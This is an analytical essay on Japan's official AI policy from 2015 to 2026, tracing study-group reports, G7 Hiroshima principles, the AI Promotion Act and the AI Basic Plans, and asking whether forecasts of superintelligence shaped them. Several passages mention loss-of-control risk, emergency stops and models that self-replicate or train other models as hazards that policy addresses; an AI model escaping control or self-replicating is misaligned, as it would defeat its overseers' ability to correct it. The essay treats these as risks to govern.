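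Matsuo also wrote an appendix to the report, arguing that AI would always remain a subsystem of human society. He reasoned that evolution made people robust and gave them goals of their own, such as survival, whereas an AI has only the goal someone sets for it and is fragile outside that goal. People would therefore always choose the goals that machines serve. The argument leaves out an AI that pursues its given goal in a way its owners did not intend. The group was less confident, and asked the ministry to study the risk that AI might run out of control "for some reason".

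The report devotes only one paragraph to the possibility that, as the population ages, intelligent systems could replace missing workers or help women and older people to work.

### Controllability, 2016 and 2017

In February 2016 the ministry set up a successor, a conference of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and economists chaired by Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo. The interim report, which the Government of Japan published that April, opens by rejecting the fear that AI will rule people, because people still design the systems and write the rules. The report nevertheless expresses the hope that readers 30 years later, when some expected the singularity to have arrived, would find the work worthwhile.

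The conference divided the spread of AI into four stages, from single systems that assist people to networks of AI that surround them. It expected the risk of losing control to appear in the last stage, when highly autonomous systems might run amok. It classed self-driving car accidents as a predictable risk, because analysts can estimate their frequency and damage, and humanity's loss of control over AI as an uncertain risk, for which no such estimate was possible. It still recommended working through several scenarios in advance and revising them as evidence came in.

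It then proposed principles for AI research, including controllability. Developers would assess whether a system might behave in unintended ways after modifying itself. They could limit its abilities by restricting its access to networks and the physical world and by building in an emergency stop. They could also shape what it tried to do through its goals, its rules and the rewards used in training. The conference cited *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for both methods, which he calls capability control and motivation selection. Officials were thus already drawing on the main academic book about superintelligence and did not need Son to introduce them to the subject.

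The Japanese term for AGI, 汎用人工知能, also appears in the interim report, in a list of participants' opinions. One opinion was that Japan should urge other countries to develop open AGI. The conference did not adopt this wording, and its own agenda refers only to making AI network systems more open.

The conference took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but its report did not forecast that AI would transform the economy. The Mitsubishi Research Institute interviewed at least five experts in each industry and estimated that AI networks would add ¥68 trillion to Japan's real GDP in 2045, about an eighth of the country's GDP when the estimate was made. The calculation left out new industries and other indirect effects, but the researchers also assumed ordinary baseline growth of about 1.5% a year for 2045, the year in which Kurzweil expected the singularity.

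Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, presented the principles to other G7 ministers at a meeting in Kagawa on 29 and 30 April 2016. She proposed international talks on the social effects of AI and on principles for developing it, and the other countries agreed, according to the Government of Japan. The Japanese handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists eight principles, the third of which is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

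By July 2017 the ministry's experts had expanded the list to nine and put it into draft guidelines for international discussion (MIC, *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society*, 2017). That October the ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Tsuchiya, 2018). Masahiko Tominaga of the ministry also named loss of control and lack of transparency as risks that countries needed to discuss (IP-Watch, *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*). The OECD adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G7 built on them four years later in Hiroshima.

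### AI for an ageing country, 2019 to 2022

The government established the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, according to Global NAPs' *Japan*. The Cabinet Office's English version begins with the declining birthrate, the ageing population, the labour shortage and rural depopulation, and presents AI as a key technology "to rescue society from these problems". The government's AI plans of 2025 and 2026 rest on much the same argument, which was at least four years old when Son gave his October 2023 speech.

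The principles deliberately leave AI undefined and apply to "highly complex information systems in general", a category at least as broad as the definition in the later AI Promotion Act. Neither their description of AI nor their vision of the future society mentions AGI, superintelligence or when either might arrive. The passages on control concern people's dependence on ordinary tools and the use of AI to manipulate people. Under the principles, people must decide for themselves how to use AI and must set its objectives. This resembles Matsuo's 2015 argument, but the principles do not claim that it will always hold.

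The national strategies that followed were just as practical. The *AI Strategy 2019* aimed to give 250,000 people a year a working knowledge of AI, and its April 2022 successor added preparation for pandemics and large disasters. Both set targets for training and adoption without predicting how capable AI would become.

### Self-learning robots by 2050

The clearest official date for very capable machines comes from the Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research. On 23 January 2020 the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation decided on a set of goals, including robots that learn and act on their own by 2050. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* specifies that these robots should equal or exceed people physically and that people should feel comfortable with them. A related target for 2050 is a system that thinks for itself and looks for important scientific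 principles. The easier targets for 2030 include robots that over 90% of people feel comfortable with under certain conditions, and robots that work unattended in specific settings under human supervision.

The education and science ministry (MEXT) gave the declining birthrate as a reason for the goal in its *R&D concept of “Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn”* (2020), which proposes robots for dangerous or understaffed work. The *Moonshot Goal 3* page of JST, the agency that runs the programme, still gives the same reason.

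| Official text | What it expects or aims for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Study group report, June 2015 | AI with near-human ability in a wide range of fields | About 2030 |
| Study group report, June 2015 | AI equal to people, including physical and social abilities | Not by 2045 |
| Study group report, June 2015 | AI that surpasses people | In the longer term, no year |
| Interim report, April 2016 | AI that can converse naturally with people | About 2030 |
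| Moonshot goal, January 2020 | Robots that learn and act on their own | 2050 |
| Moonshot goal, January 2020 | A system that looks for scientific principles by itself | 2050 |

The forecast about conversation was much too late, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials who compared their old forecasts with the new chatbots had good reason to expect faster progress, regardless of Son's predictions.

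In September 2025, 15 months after Son predicted ASI within ten years, the Government of Japan put a draft revision of the 2050 goal before an advisory committee. The draft kept 2050 as the date for both the self-learning robots and automated scientific discovery. Anyone who expected superintelligence by 2034 would want an earlier date for automated discovery, although a council decision from 2020 is slow to change.

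The draft did add a target for 2030: a prototype humanoid robot that can, with human help, complete a series of tasks in places such as factories and care homes, and that private investors might fund. The draft uses 汎用 in the everyday sense to describe a robot that can do many jobs. American and Chinese companies were already building humanoids by then, and their progress explains the new target better than a forecast of superintelligence does.

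### The summit mandate and the domestic summary, May 2023

On 20 May 2023 the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. The communiqué's passage on the process does not mention AGI or give a date for human-level AI.

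The mandate came four and a half months before Son's October 2023 speech, and nothing in it resembles his earlier, looser predictions. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause of the mandate. Sam Altman had visited Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April, well before SoftBank invested in OpenAI, and the G7's digital ministers had already agreed at the end of that month to hold talks on generative AI.

At home, Kishida's government had just created the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts with Matsuo in the chair. On 26 May, five days after the summit ended, the council published a provisional summary of issues, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理*. It lists seven risks:

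- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- the use of generative AI in schools
- copyright infringement
- higher unemployment

The list includes neither AGI nor loss of control, and it gives no date for more powerful systems. All seven risks concerned tools that people were already using or would soon be able to use. The council spent much of the rest of the summary on how Japan could use AI more widely and develop it at home, for which it wanted more computing power and better data.

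The last risk on the list, that AI could displace workers, seems to conflict with the usual case for AI in Japan, which is that it can ease the labor shortage. The two concerns are compatible, since AI could displace office staff in Tokyo while rural care homes still lack nurses, but they lead to different policies. Officials therefore did not see AI only as an answer to population decline, even within domestic policy.

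### The principles and the code of conduct, October 2023

The ministers reported on 7 September that they would draft principles and a code of conduct, and the G7 leaders published both on 30 October. The 11 guiding principles apply to organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", meaning the most advanced systems, "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The code of conduct sets out 11 matching actions in more detail. Both documents are voluntary.

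The definition is relative, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. It doesn't mention AGI or set a capability threshold, but it would cover an AGI as soon as a company built one. The LDP's later proposal to extend the process to AGI would therefore add emphasis and perhaps specific duties, but arguably wouldn't bring any new systems under the process.

The first action in the code asks developers to find, assess and reduce risks before and after they release a system. The risks it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It then lists discrimination, threats to democracy and chain reactions that could harm an entire city.

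In 2015, the communications ministry's study group discussed a loop in which each AI builds a better one. Models that train other models are close to this loop, but the Hiroshima Process code of conduct treats them as a danger to test for today and does not predict that they will lead to superintelligence. A model can copy itself or help train another without being better than people at most things.

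The wording of the G7 code can be traced to the United States. On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that listed risks including weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and the capacity of models to "self-replicate". The G7 code follows that list closely and adds the training of other models. The American text explains the code's wording far better than Son's speech, which might seem connected because he gave it 26 days before the G7 published the code. The American text shares the code's phrases and came out ten weeks before he spoke.

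Population decline appears neither in the code's list of risks nor in its account of what AI is for. Under the ninth action, developers should give priority to the world's greatest challenges, including the climate crisis, global health and education. Labour shortages and ageing, with which the Cabinet Office opened its 2019 principles, are not mentioned. Seven governments negotiated the text, and some had little reason to adopt a Japanese concern. But Japan chaired the talks and endorsed the result, so language about the dangers of advanced AI was fully official in Japan by the end of 2023.

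### From principles to company reports, December 2023 onwards

The G7's digital ministers agreed on a comprehensive policy framework on 1 December 2023, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. It combined the principles and the code with an OECD report on generative AI and a plan for joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles, where applicable, from developers to everyone who works with or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use.

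In April 2024 Japan's communications and economy ministries issued voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which include the Hiroshima principles in a section for companies that deal with advanced AI. This put language about severe risks into Japan's domestic guidance, alongside advice on privacy and fairness.

Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024 to win support beyond the G7. Its members endorse the aims of the process but take on no legal duties. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had more than 50 by early 2025. This growth shows that many governments, including some with young and growing populations, found the Hiroshima vocabulary acceptable.

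The code still had no way to show whether companies followed it. The OECD tested a questionnaire with developers in the summer of 2024 and launched the final reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had submitted reports when the OECD first analysed them that year. Participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices, so the reports are better evidence of what developers will promise publicly than of how safe their models are.

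SoftBank Corp., the telecoms subsidiary, was among the first 13 companies to pledge to submit a report, alongside OpenAI, Google, NTT and Fujitsu. The pledge is a documented contact between a SoftBank company and an official process, but the G7 had settled the code more than a year earlier, and the report's questions are about how a company manages its existing models.

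## The AI Promotion Act of 2025 and what ministers told the Diet about AGI

The AI Promotion Act does not mention AGI, superintelligence or population decline. The government defended the law on the grounds that Japan was slow to develop and use AI and that many citizens were worried about it. Neither reason depended on a forecast of what AI would become.

### From an expert report to a law

The AI Strategy Council had listed seven risks of AI in May 2023. On 2 August 2024 it gained a sister body, the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会), to consider what an AI law should contain. The study group published a draft interim report on 26 December and took public comments until 23 January 2025, according to the lawyer 福岡 (2025) in *AI新法を読み解く*. The experts advised the government to respect companies' own efforts and to add binding rules only where it could not rely on those efforts. They also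 wanted a stronger central body for AI policy, which became the AI Strategic Headquarters.

On 4 February 2025, the digital minister Masaaki Taira told the experts meeting to discuss the revised report that Japan aimed to be the most AI-friendly country in the world and that this basic stance would not change, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The slogan came from the LDP, where Taira's project team had used it in the subtitle of the party's 2024 AI white paper before he joined the cabinet. The Government of Japan's English outline of the finished Act uses a version of it, "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". A claim that Son influenced the law would need similar evidence of a distinctive phrase and a person who brought it into government.

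Son had again brought forward his forecast of AGI in a speech in Tokyo the day before that meeting. The draft had already been public for more than five weeks, so the speech could not have influenced it. His 2023 and 2024 forecasts came early enough to do so, but ordinary worry about falling behind could explain the experts' advice just as well. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the AI Strategy Council, had joined SoftBank Group's board in 2019. If Matsuo brought Son's timetable into the discussions, the law shows no sign of it.

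The cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, later told the council that the government had followed the interim report, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The lower house passed the bill on 24 April, Baker McKenzie reported. The upper house passed it on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

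Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, the day the government promulgated it. The supplementary provisions gave the cabinet up to three months to choose a start date for the chapters on the national plan and the headquarters. The cabinet chose 1 September, and the headquarters first met on 12 September.

### The figures behind the two reasons

The Cabinet Office made its case for the law in a one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. Its investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, its usage figures from a communications ministry survey, and its figures on public attitudes from a study by the accounting firm KPMG.

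| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | Not given |
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

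Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. The American total was 96 times larger, and about 15 times larger as a share of GDP. These figures make it hard to dispute that Japan lagged, regardless of Son's views or anyone else's about AGI.

KPMG and the University of Queensland surveyed people for the 2023 study in September and October 2022. This was before ChatGPT came out and a year before Son first gave a date for AGI, so the worry that respondents expressed cannot have been a reaction to either. The questions were also about rules in general, so the answers show only that Japanese people had little confidence in existing safeguards.

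The two reasons favor different policies. A government that wants more investment has a motive to regulate lightly, while 77% of the Japanese respondents wanted regulation. The Act mostly serves the aim of increasing investment, and it addresses the public's worry through guidelines, investigations and advice.

### What the articles require

Article 1 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025, official English version) describes AI as a fundamental technology for developing Japan's economy and society. The Act's final aims are better lives for citizens and the sound development of the national economy.

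Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan should keep its own ability to research and develop AI and make its AI industries more competitive, because AI makes government and business more efficient, creates new industries and matters for national security. Policy should cover everything from basic research to everyday use. Japan should also try to lead international cooperation on AI.

The fourth paragraph of Article 3 covers AI that people develop or use "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods", which could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other damage to citizens' lives and rights. It names transparency and "other necessary measures" as the remedy. The drafters were thinking mainly of people who misuse AI. "Inappropriate methods" could perhaps cover a system that escaped its developers' control, but that reading is strained, and the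 communications ministry's experts had described loss of control much more directly in 2016.

Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines that follow the purpose of international norms. This gives the government a legal basis for bringing the Hiroshima AI Process, including its language about severe risks, into domestic policy. The guidelines can therefore cover dangers that the Act leaves out, but they are not binding.

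Article 16 has the government collect information about AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. On 30 July 2025 Kiuchi briefed foreign journalists with slides that list the big technology companies' safety measures among the subjects for government research (Foreign Press Center Japan [FPCJ], 2025). But the Act gives officials no explicit power to enter a company, demand its records or test a model before release.

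Article 18 requires a national AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet has adopted two so far. Much of the practical policy is in those plans, which the cabinet can change without the Diet's approval.

*Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the only direct duty on companies as one to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. In the official translation of Article 7, however, companies "must cooperate", while "endeavor" applies to their own adoption of AI and, under Article 8, to citizens' cooperation. In practice the difference is small because no article of the Act provides for a fine or any other penalty.

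A company might still face embarrassment. FPF notes Japanese press reports that the government would probably be able to name companies in serious cases. Article 16 does not mention naming, but it does let the government "provide information". Such publicity would worry a Japanese bank with a domestic reputation to protect more than an American developer with most of its customers elsewhere.

The European Union and South Korea both fine companies that break their AI laws. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $21,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Both laws also treat models differently if training them took a very large amount of computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶.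 Computing power is a rough proxy for ability, but developers can use these thresholds to see when extra duties begin, and Japan's Act doesn't set one.

### Efficiency without population decline

The English text of the Act mentions efficiency three times, as a benefit of AI for government and business, but gives no reason why efficiency might be urgent. Nothing in the text supports the idea that lawmakers wrote the Act in response to demographic change.

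| Subject | In the Act's English text |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Articles 3, 4 and 7 |
| Productivity | None |
| Population, ageing, birthrate or labour shortage | None |
| AGI or superintelligence | None |
| Threshold of capability or computing power | None |
| "Risk" or "safety" | Neither word |
| Penalties | None |

The official outlines of the law don't connect efficiency to the labour shortage, so the demographic argument is part of the policy around the Act, not of the Act itself. Some of the drafters probably made the connection, but companies in countries with plenty of workers want efficiency too.

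Once ministers had to explain what AI was for, they quickly made that argument. Kiuchi's July 2025 slides include relief from labour shortages among AI's benefits. They list crime, data leaks, cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses as risks. This list is similar to the AI Strategy Council's from 2023 and does not mention AGI.

A year later, slides by the Cabinet Office's AI政策推進室 (2026), the office that promotes AI policy, put numbers on the demographic case. They project that the working-age population outside Tokyo will fall by about 15 million people, or a fifth, in 30 years. They also cite an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could cut working hours by 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Together, the figures suggest that machines could replace most of the lost labour, but only if the hours are saved where workers are needed,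 since time saved in an Osaka office does not fill a vacancy in a rural care home.

The industries with the worst labour shortages have also been slow to adopt generative AI. In October 2026 the government's figures put its use at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Some of this is unsurprising, because chatbots cannot do physical work such as lifting patients or unloading lorries. This limitation explains why officials who approach AI as a response to labour shortages are so interested in robots.

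### Whether the Act covers very advanced AI

A critic can fairly object that the Act treats an invoice-sorting program and a possible superintelligence alike. FPF points out that the Act has no category for high-risk or high-impact AI. Developers have the same duty to cooperate whatever their systems can do, and none face penalties under the Act.

In 2025 the government responded that the new law did not have to cover everything. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) presented the bill as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which already apply when someone uses AI to commit fraud or sells a dangerous medical device. The Act's supplementary provisions also require the government to review the law in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act if necessary, but they set no deadline. Supporters of this approach argue that detailed rules for a fast-moving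 technology soon go out of date.

I find no flaw in that answer as far as misuse goes, but it is much weaker for loss of control.

Criminal law depends on finding an offender, and there may not be one when an AI behaves in ways nobody intended. Under Article 16, officials also analyse harm to people's rights after it has happened, which is a reasonable way to learn from data leaks but not from disasters.

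On 24 April 2025, before the bill passed, the lower house's Cabinet Committee attached a 15-point resolution, which the government has published. Such resolutions are not binding, although ministers customarily promise to respect them. The committee asked for constant review of the law because AI was advancing at an accelerating pace. It also asked the government to consider regulation scaled to the level of risk if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, and to look for effective measures against companies that ignored guidance on serious risks. The LDP later called for penalties.

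In the first point of its resolution, the committee calls for research on AI alignment, which it describes as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The upper house's resolution, also published by the Government of Japan, has the same wording. Researchers who worry about superintelligence did much to popularise the term "alignment", but developers also use it for the everyday work of making chatbots follow instructions. The resolutions support the research that a believer in ASI would want, without endorsing any forecast. They are also the Diet's statements, and count as official only so far as ministers adopt them.

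According to the Government of Japan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters on 10 July 2026 that the government would actively review the Act and related systems so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. She gave cyberattacks as an example of new risks and did not mention AGI.

The review has since moved to two other bodies. A new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, met on 22 October with a review of the Act among its five draft issues (春夏冬, 2026, *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*). The other issues include contracts made by AI agents and work legally reserved for professions such as law. On 26 October, the Expert Panel on AI Strategy took up plans for a working group to discuss amending the Act, according to 日本時事新聞. The council intends to work out stronger AI governance only after the New Year, so an amendment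 is unlikely before 2027.

### What ministers and officials have said

Ministers have spoken about losing control of AI without predicting when it might happen. At the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, on 12 September 2025, the communications minister Seiichiro Murakami said that people had warned of military use abroad and of humans losing control of AI. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies and bring in specialists before it wrote the national plan, according to minutes published by the Government of Japan.

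This is official language about one of the main dangers of superintelligence, but it probably did not come from Son. Murakami's ministry had been discussing loss of control since 2015 and proposed controllability as a principle to the G7 in 2016. The minister was also relaying other people's warnings to colleagues, not to the Diet.

A Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper of April 2026 for the Expert Panel includes one adviser's opinion, from a working group, that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that the very rapid gains of recent years would not continue. The same adviser argued that even an excellent model could not solve each industry's problems without a lot of work specific to that industry. Progress stayed rapid through the rest of 2026, contrary to the predicted slowdown. The argument for specialised work does not depend on that prediction, and it fits the government's interest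 in vertical AI. The paper records the adviser's view as one opinion among several, so its inclusion does not show that officials agreed with it.

On 8 July 2026 Takahiro Anno, the leader of the small party Team Mirai, asked an upper-house committee of the Diet about unemployment caused by AI. He used the internet slang verb ギュられる (*gyurareru*), a passive form made from シンギュラリティ (*shingyurariti*, "singularity"). It means roughly "to get singularitied", or to lose one's job or role to AI. He said that computer science students in particular feared this, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「AI失業」近未来の日本でも増える恐れに警鐘 チームみらい安野氏が国会で繰り返した「謎」のキーワード* (2026).

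Anno cited a 2025 Stanford study that found employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to other jobs since ChatGPT appeared. Anno asked the labour ministry which statistics it used to track such effects in Japan, and whether it would monitor those occupations closely. The ministry replied that AI had not had a large effect so far, even on young people.

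A search of the Diet's transcripts for "AGI" or 超知能 (superintelligence) could easily miss this exchange, although the slang comes from the idea of machines overtaking people. A search for "singularity" would find it, but readers might expect a debate about superintelligence, when Anno was asking for better employment statistics. Takaichi's answer of 8 October 2026 on the American term "SI" could be misread in a similar way, as it concerned only what to call AI.

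Neither answer gives a date for AGI or ASI, and neither question depended on Son's forecasts. These two exchanges therefore do not show that a minister has accepted the ten-year horizon.

### Politicians outside the government

Anno, the leader of Team Mirai, has the background closest to AI of any opposition politician. Anno is an AI engineer and science fiction writer, and Team Mirai won 11 seats in the 2026 lower-house election, according to HuffPost Korea's interview with Anno (2026). In an interview broadcast on 26 July, Anno said that AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*.

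That is a large claim, and Son would probably agree with it, but it does not require ASI. Cheap machine reasoning could transform offices and ministries without surpassing the best people at everything. Anno's warnings also concern the near future. In October he said that models with strong cyberattack abilities were spreading and that the government needed to respond quickly, according to ITmedia AI＋'s *チームみらい安野氏「サイバー攻撃能力の高いAIモデルが拡散」 相次ぐ情報漏えい受け「対応を急ぐ必要がある」* (2026).

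The Japanese Communist Party has gone much further. On 7 September 2026 Taku Yamazoe, one of its upper-house members, wrote on X that AI might escape human control and called for a debate on international rules. The post shared a report that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had warned of a threat to humanity's existence, according to J-CAST ニュース's *AIは「人類の制御を超えて暴走しかねない」 共産・山添拓氏、国際的な規制の議論訴え* (2026).

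On 1 October, Diet members from the Japanese Communist Party (日本共産党) sent the government a list of demands, *「AI開発」に関する政府への申し入れ*. They want Japan to press the United States, China and other countries developing AI to pause or ban work on frontier AI, the most capable current models, and to seek an international agreement on safety checks and human control. They also want an independent body in Japan to assess the most advanced systems. They accuse the government of putting development, adoption and competitiveness first, which fairly describes the Act's priorities.

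The party bases its case for urgency partly on warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and, on jobs and wages, the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. It does not cite Son, although he is Japan's best-known forecaster of superintelligence and had spent three years predicting when it would arrive. Japanese politicians who want to warn about AI can quote the American developers directly.

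One of the demands would nevertheless very likely cover SoftBank Group, because of its investment in OpenAI. Without naming any company, the party wants the state to investigate and supervise companies and investors that put huge sums into AI development, as well as those that build AI or use it on a large scale.

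## The AI Basic Plans of December 2025 and July 2026

The AI Promotion Act doesn't mention population decline, but both national plans the cabinet has adopted under it put population decline first among the problems AI should help solve. They present AI mainly as a way for a country with too few workers to produce more. Neither plan mentions AGI or superintelligence, although the second makes much stronger claims than the first about what AI can already do.

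### The first plan

The AI Strategic Headquarters approved the first plan on 19 December 2025. The Japanese government's minutes show that the meeting ran from 10:20 to 10:30 and record remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and 13 others, so most of them must have submitted their remarks in writing. The headquarters adopted the draft unchanged, so anyone who wanted different wording had to reach the officials or the outside experts well before that morning.

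Several ministers cited Japan's demographics as a reason to use AI. Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, said that a country facing population decline could not do without the spread of AI. The agriculture minister pointed to ageing and understaffed farms. The land ministry wants to cut the number of people on construction sites by at least 30% by fiscal 2040, partly by using AI. All of this would help Japan cope with having fewer workers. Only the minister for children's policy described a use of AI aimed at the population itself, saying that marriage-support centres run by local governments will use it to match their members.

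The cabinet adopted the plan, titled *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* in English (Cabinet Office, 2025), on 23 December. Its first chapter lists population decline, insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages as longstanding problems that AI could help to resolve. The Government of Japan gave evidence for the last two in slides issued in July 2026. Japanese companies' capital spending has stayed between ¥80 trillion and ¥90 trillion a year for 30 years. Real wages per person rose by about 3% over that period, compared with about 50% in the United States.

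### What changed in seven months

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI" | "Japan AI Transformation" |
| Longstanding problems | Population decline, weak domestic investment, stagnant wages | The same three |
| Most advanced AI described | AI agents that carry out business tasks, and physical AI | Agentic AI, "AI creating AI", and AI able to make and carry out decisions |
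| Dependence on foreign AI | State sovereignty as a consideration | "AI Sovereignty" as a goal |
| Reorganisation around AI | Management reform in companies | Every organisation, including the government |
| Staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute | About twice as many | More, but no number |
| AGI, superintelligence or an arrival date | None | None |

The second plan is more confident that AI can help solve the three problems. In the first plan, AI "could" be a means of solving them, and in the second it "contributes" to solving them. The Japanese verbs differ in the same way (なり得る and 貢献する). The second plan supports this with projections, but it gives no evidence that AI had already eased any of them.

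The largest addition in the July 2026 plan is agentic AI, which plans, acts, checks the result and corrects itself to reach a goal. The first plan already described AI agents that could carry out business operations on their own. The second treats agentic AI as the start of a new period, in which AI is beginning to run entire operations in industry, government and national security. It concludes that Japan's economic and military strength depends on how well the country uses these systems.

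The second plan also gives more prominence to "AI transformation", or AX. In the Japanese text of the first plan, the term appears in a footnote about reforming companies. Under the second plan, every organisation should "fundamentally review decision-making and the conduct of operations on the premise of AI". The government intends to start with itself and to rewrite rules and institutions to match.

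The first plan already aimed to make Japan autonomous in AI and indispensable to others, and the second turned this into a goal of open "AI Sovereignty". The government would run several models side by side to avoid depending too much on any one country or company, and would ensure that defence and critical infrastructure could keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off. This policy makes sense as long as several companies sell models of similar quality. Masayoshi Son expects something closer to a winner-takes-all market for ASI, in which case a choice between several weaker models would give Japan much less protection.

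### Checking the Japanese

The Japanese texts have the same omissions as the English ones. Neither the text that the Government of Japan presented to the headquarters on 19 December nor its draft of 10 July uses the terms AGI, 汎用人工知能 (artificial general intelligence) or 超知能 (superintelligence). Neither contains a prediction of when AI will reach human level. The first plan has no future dates, and the only one in the second is fiscal 2040, in a footnote about investment.

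汎用 on its own appears once, in a footnote in the July plan about specialists who fit AI to a particular workplace instead of selling a generic product. The government's slides from the same month use 汎用AI in its everyday sense, to mean a "wide but shallow" tool, the opposite of vertical AI.

The second plan's most striking phrase, "AI creating AI", also has a narrower meaning in the Japanese. The July text explains it in brackets as the practical use of AI coding, though the phrase alone could also describe the loop of self-improvement that the communications ministry's study group discussed in 2015. The wording echoes the plan's slogan for its second group of policies, "Create AI" (AIを創る). The plan recognizes that AI now writes software, including software for AI, but draws no conclusion about where that might lead.

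The English translation of the first plan omits anxiety about jobs and the economy (雇用・経済不安), which the Japanese lists among AI's social risks, between disinformation and cyberattacks. Officials therefore counted jobs among AI's risks in December 2025, though a reader of the translation alone would think they first did so in July 2026. The AI Strategy Council had already listed higher unemployment as a risk in 2023.

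The risk lists omit loss of control in both languages, although the communications minister had raised it at the headquarters' first meeting. The second plan's closest phrase is "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", which is more like a power cut than an AI that resists correction.

### Government staff and safety evaluators

In December Takaichi promised that more than 100,000 government employees would be able to use Gennai (源内), the government's own generative AI system, from May 2026. The July plan puts the number at 180,000. The rollout is faster than promised, but the number is little evidence of how often employees use the system or what work it saves them.

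In the communications ministry's surveys, the share of individuals using generative AI also rose, from 9% in 2023 to 26.7% a year later, but the gap with the United States widened from 37 percentage points to 42. The two years aren't strictly comparable because the later survey counted any experience of use. The government's slides also cite a Microsoft measure for early 2026, which puts Japan at 22.5%, behind the United States but ahead of China. In the ministry's surveys China is far ahead of Japan, so the ranking depends heavily on what is measured.

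The plans are less clear about how many people would test AI for danger. The first plan promised to double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) immediately, using Britain's institute, which has about 200 people, as the benchmark. Takaichi told ministers at the December meeting to aim for 200. Doubling would reach that total only if AISI already had about 100 people.

The second plan gives AISI more to do, including evaluating the most capable models for threats to national security. It promises more technical staff but no longer gives a number. The July slides still mention doubling the staff, so the government has probably not dropped that target, but leaving the number out of the plan makes it harder to hold anyone to it.

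### Hours saved and output gained

The Mizuho estimate of 17.2% of working hours, or about 12 million workers, implies a workforce of about 70 million. That is roughly everyone employed in Japan, so the estimate is an average across the whole economy. The July slides propose moving people whose time AI frees into occupations that remain short of staff.

The second plan gives a more modest estimate, that faster adoption of AI will raise growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.2 percentage points a year. TFP rises when a country produces more with the same amount of labour and capital. The Cabinet Secretariat and Cabinet Office's *Impact of Japan's Growth Strategy on the TFP Growth Rate* (2026) takes the estimate from an OECD study by Filippucci and colleagues and applies it to the periods up to about 2031 and 2036. In the Japanese version of the table, the Government of Japan expects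 half as much from large investments that replace old equipment, and the same from foreign direct investment.

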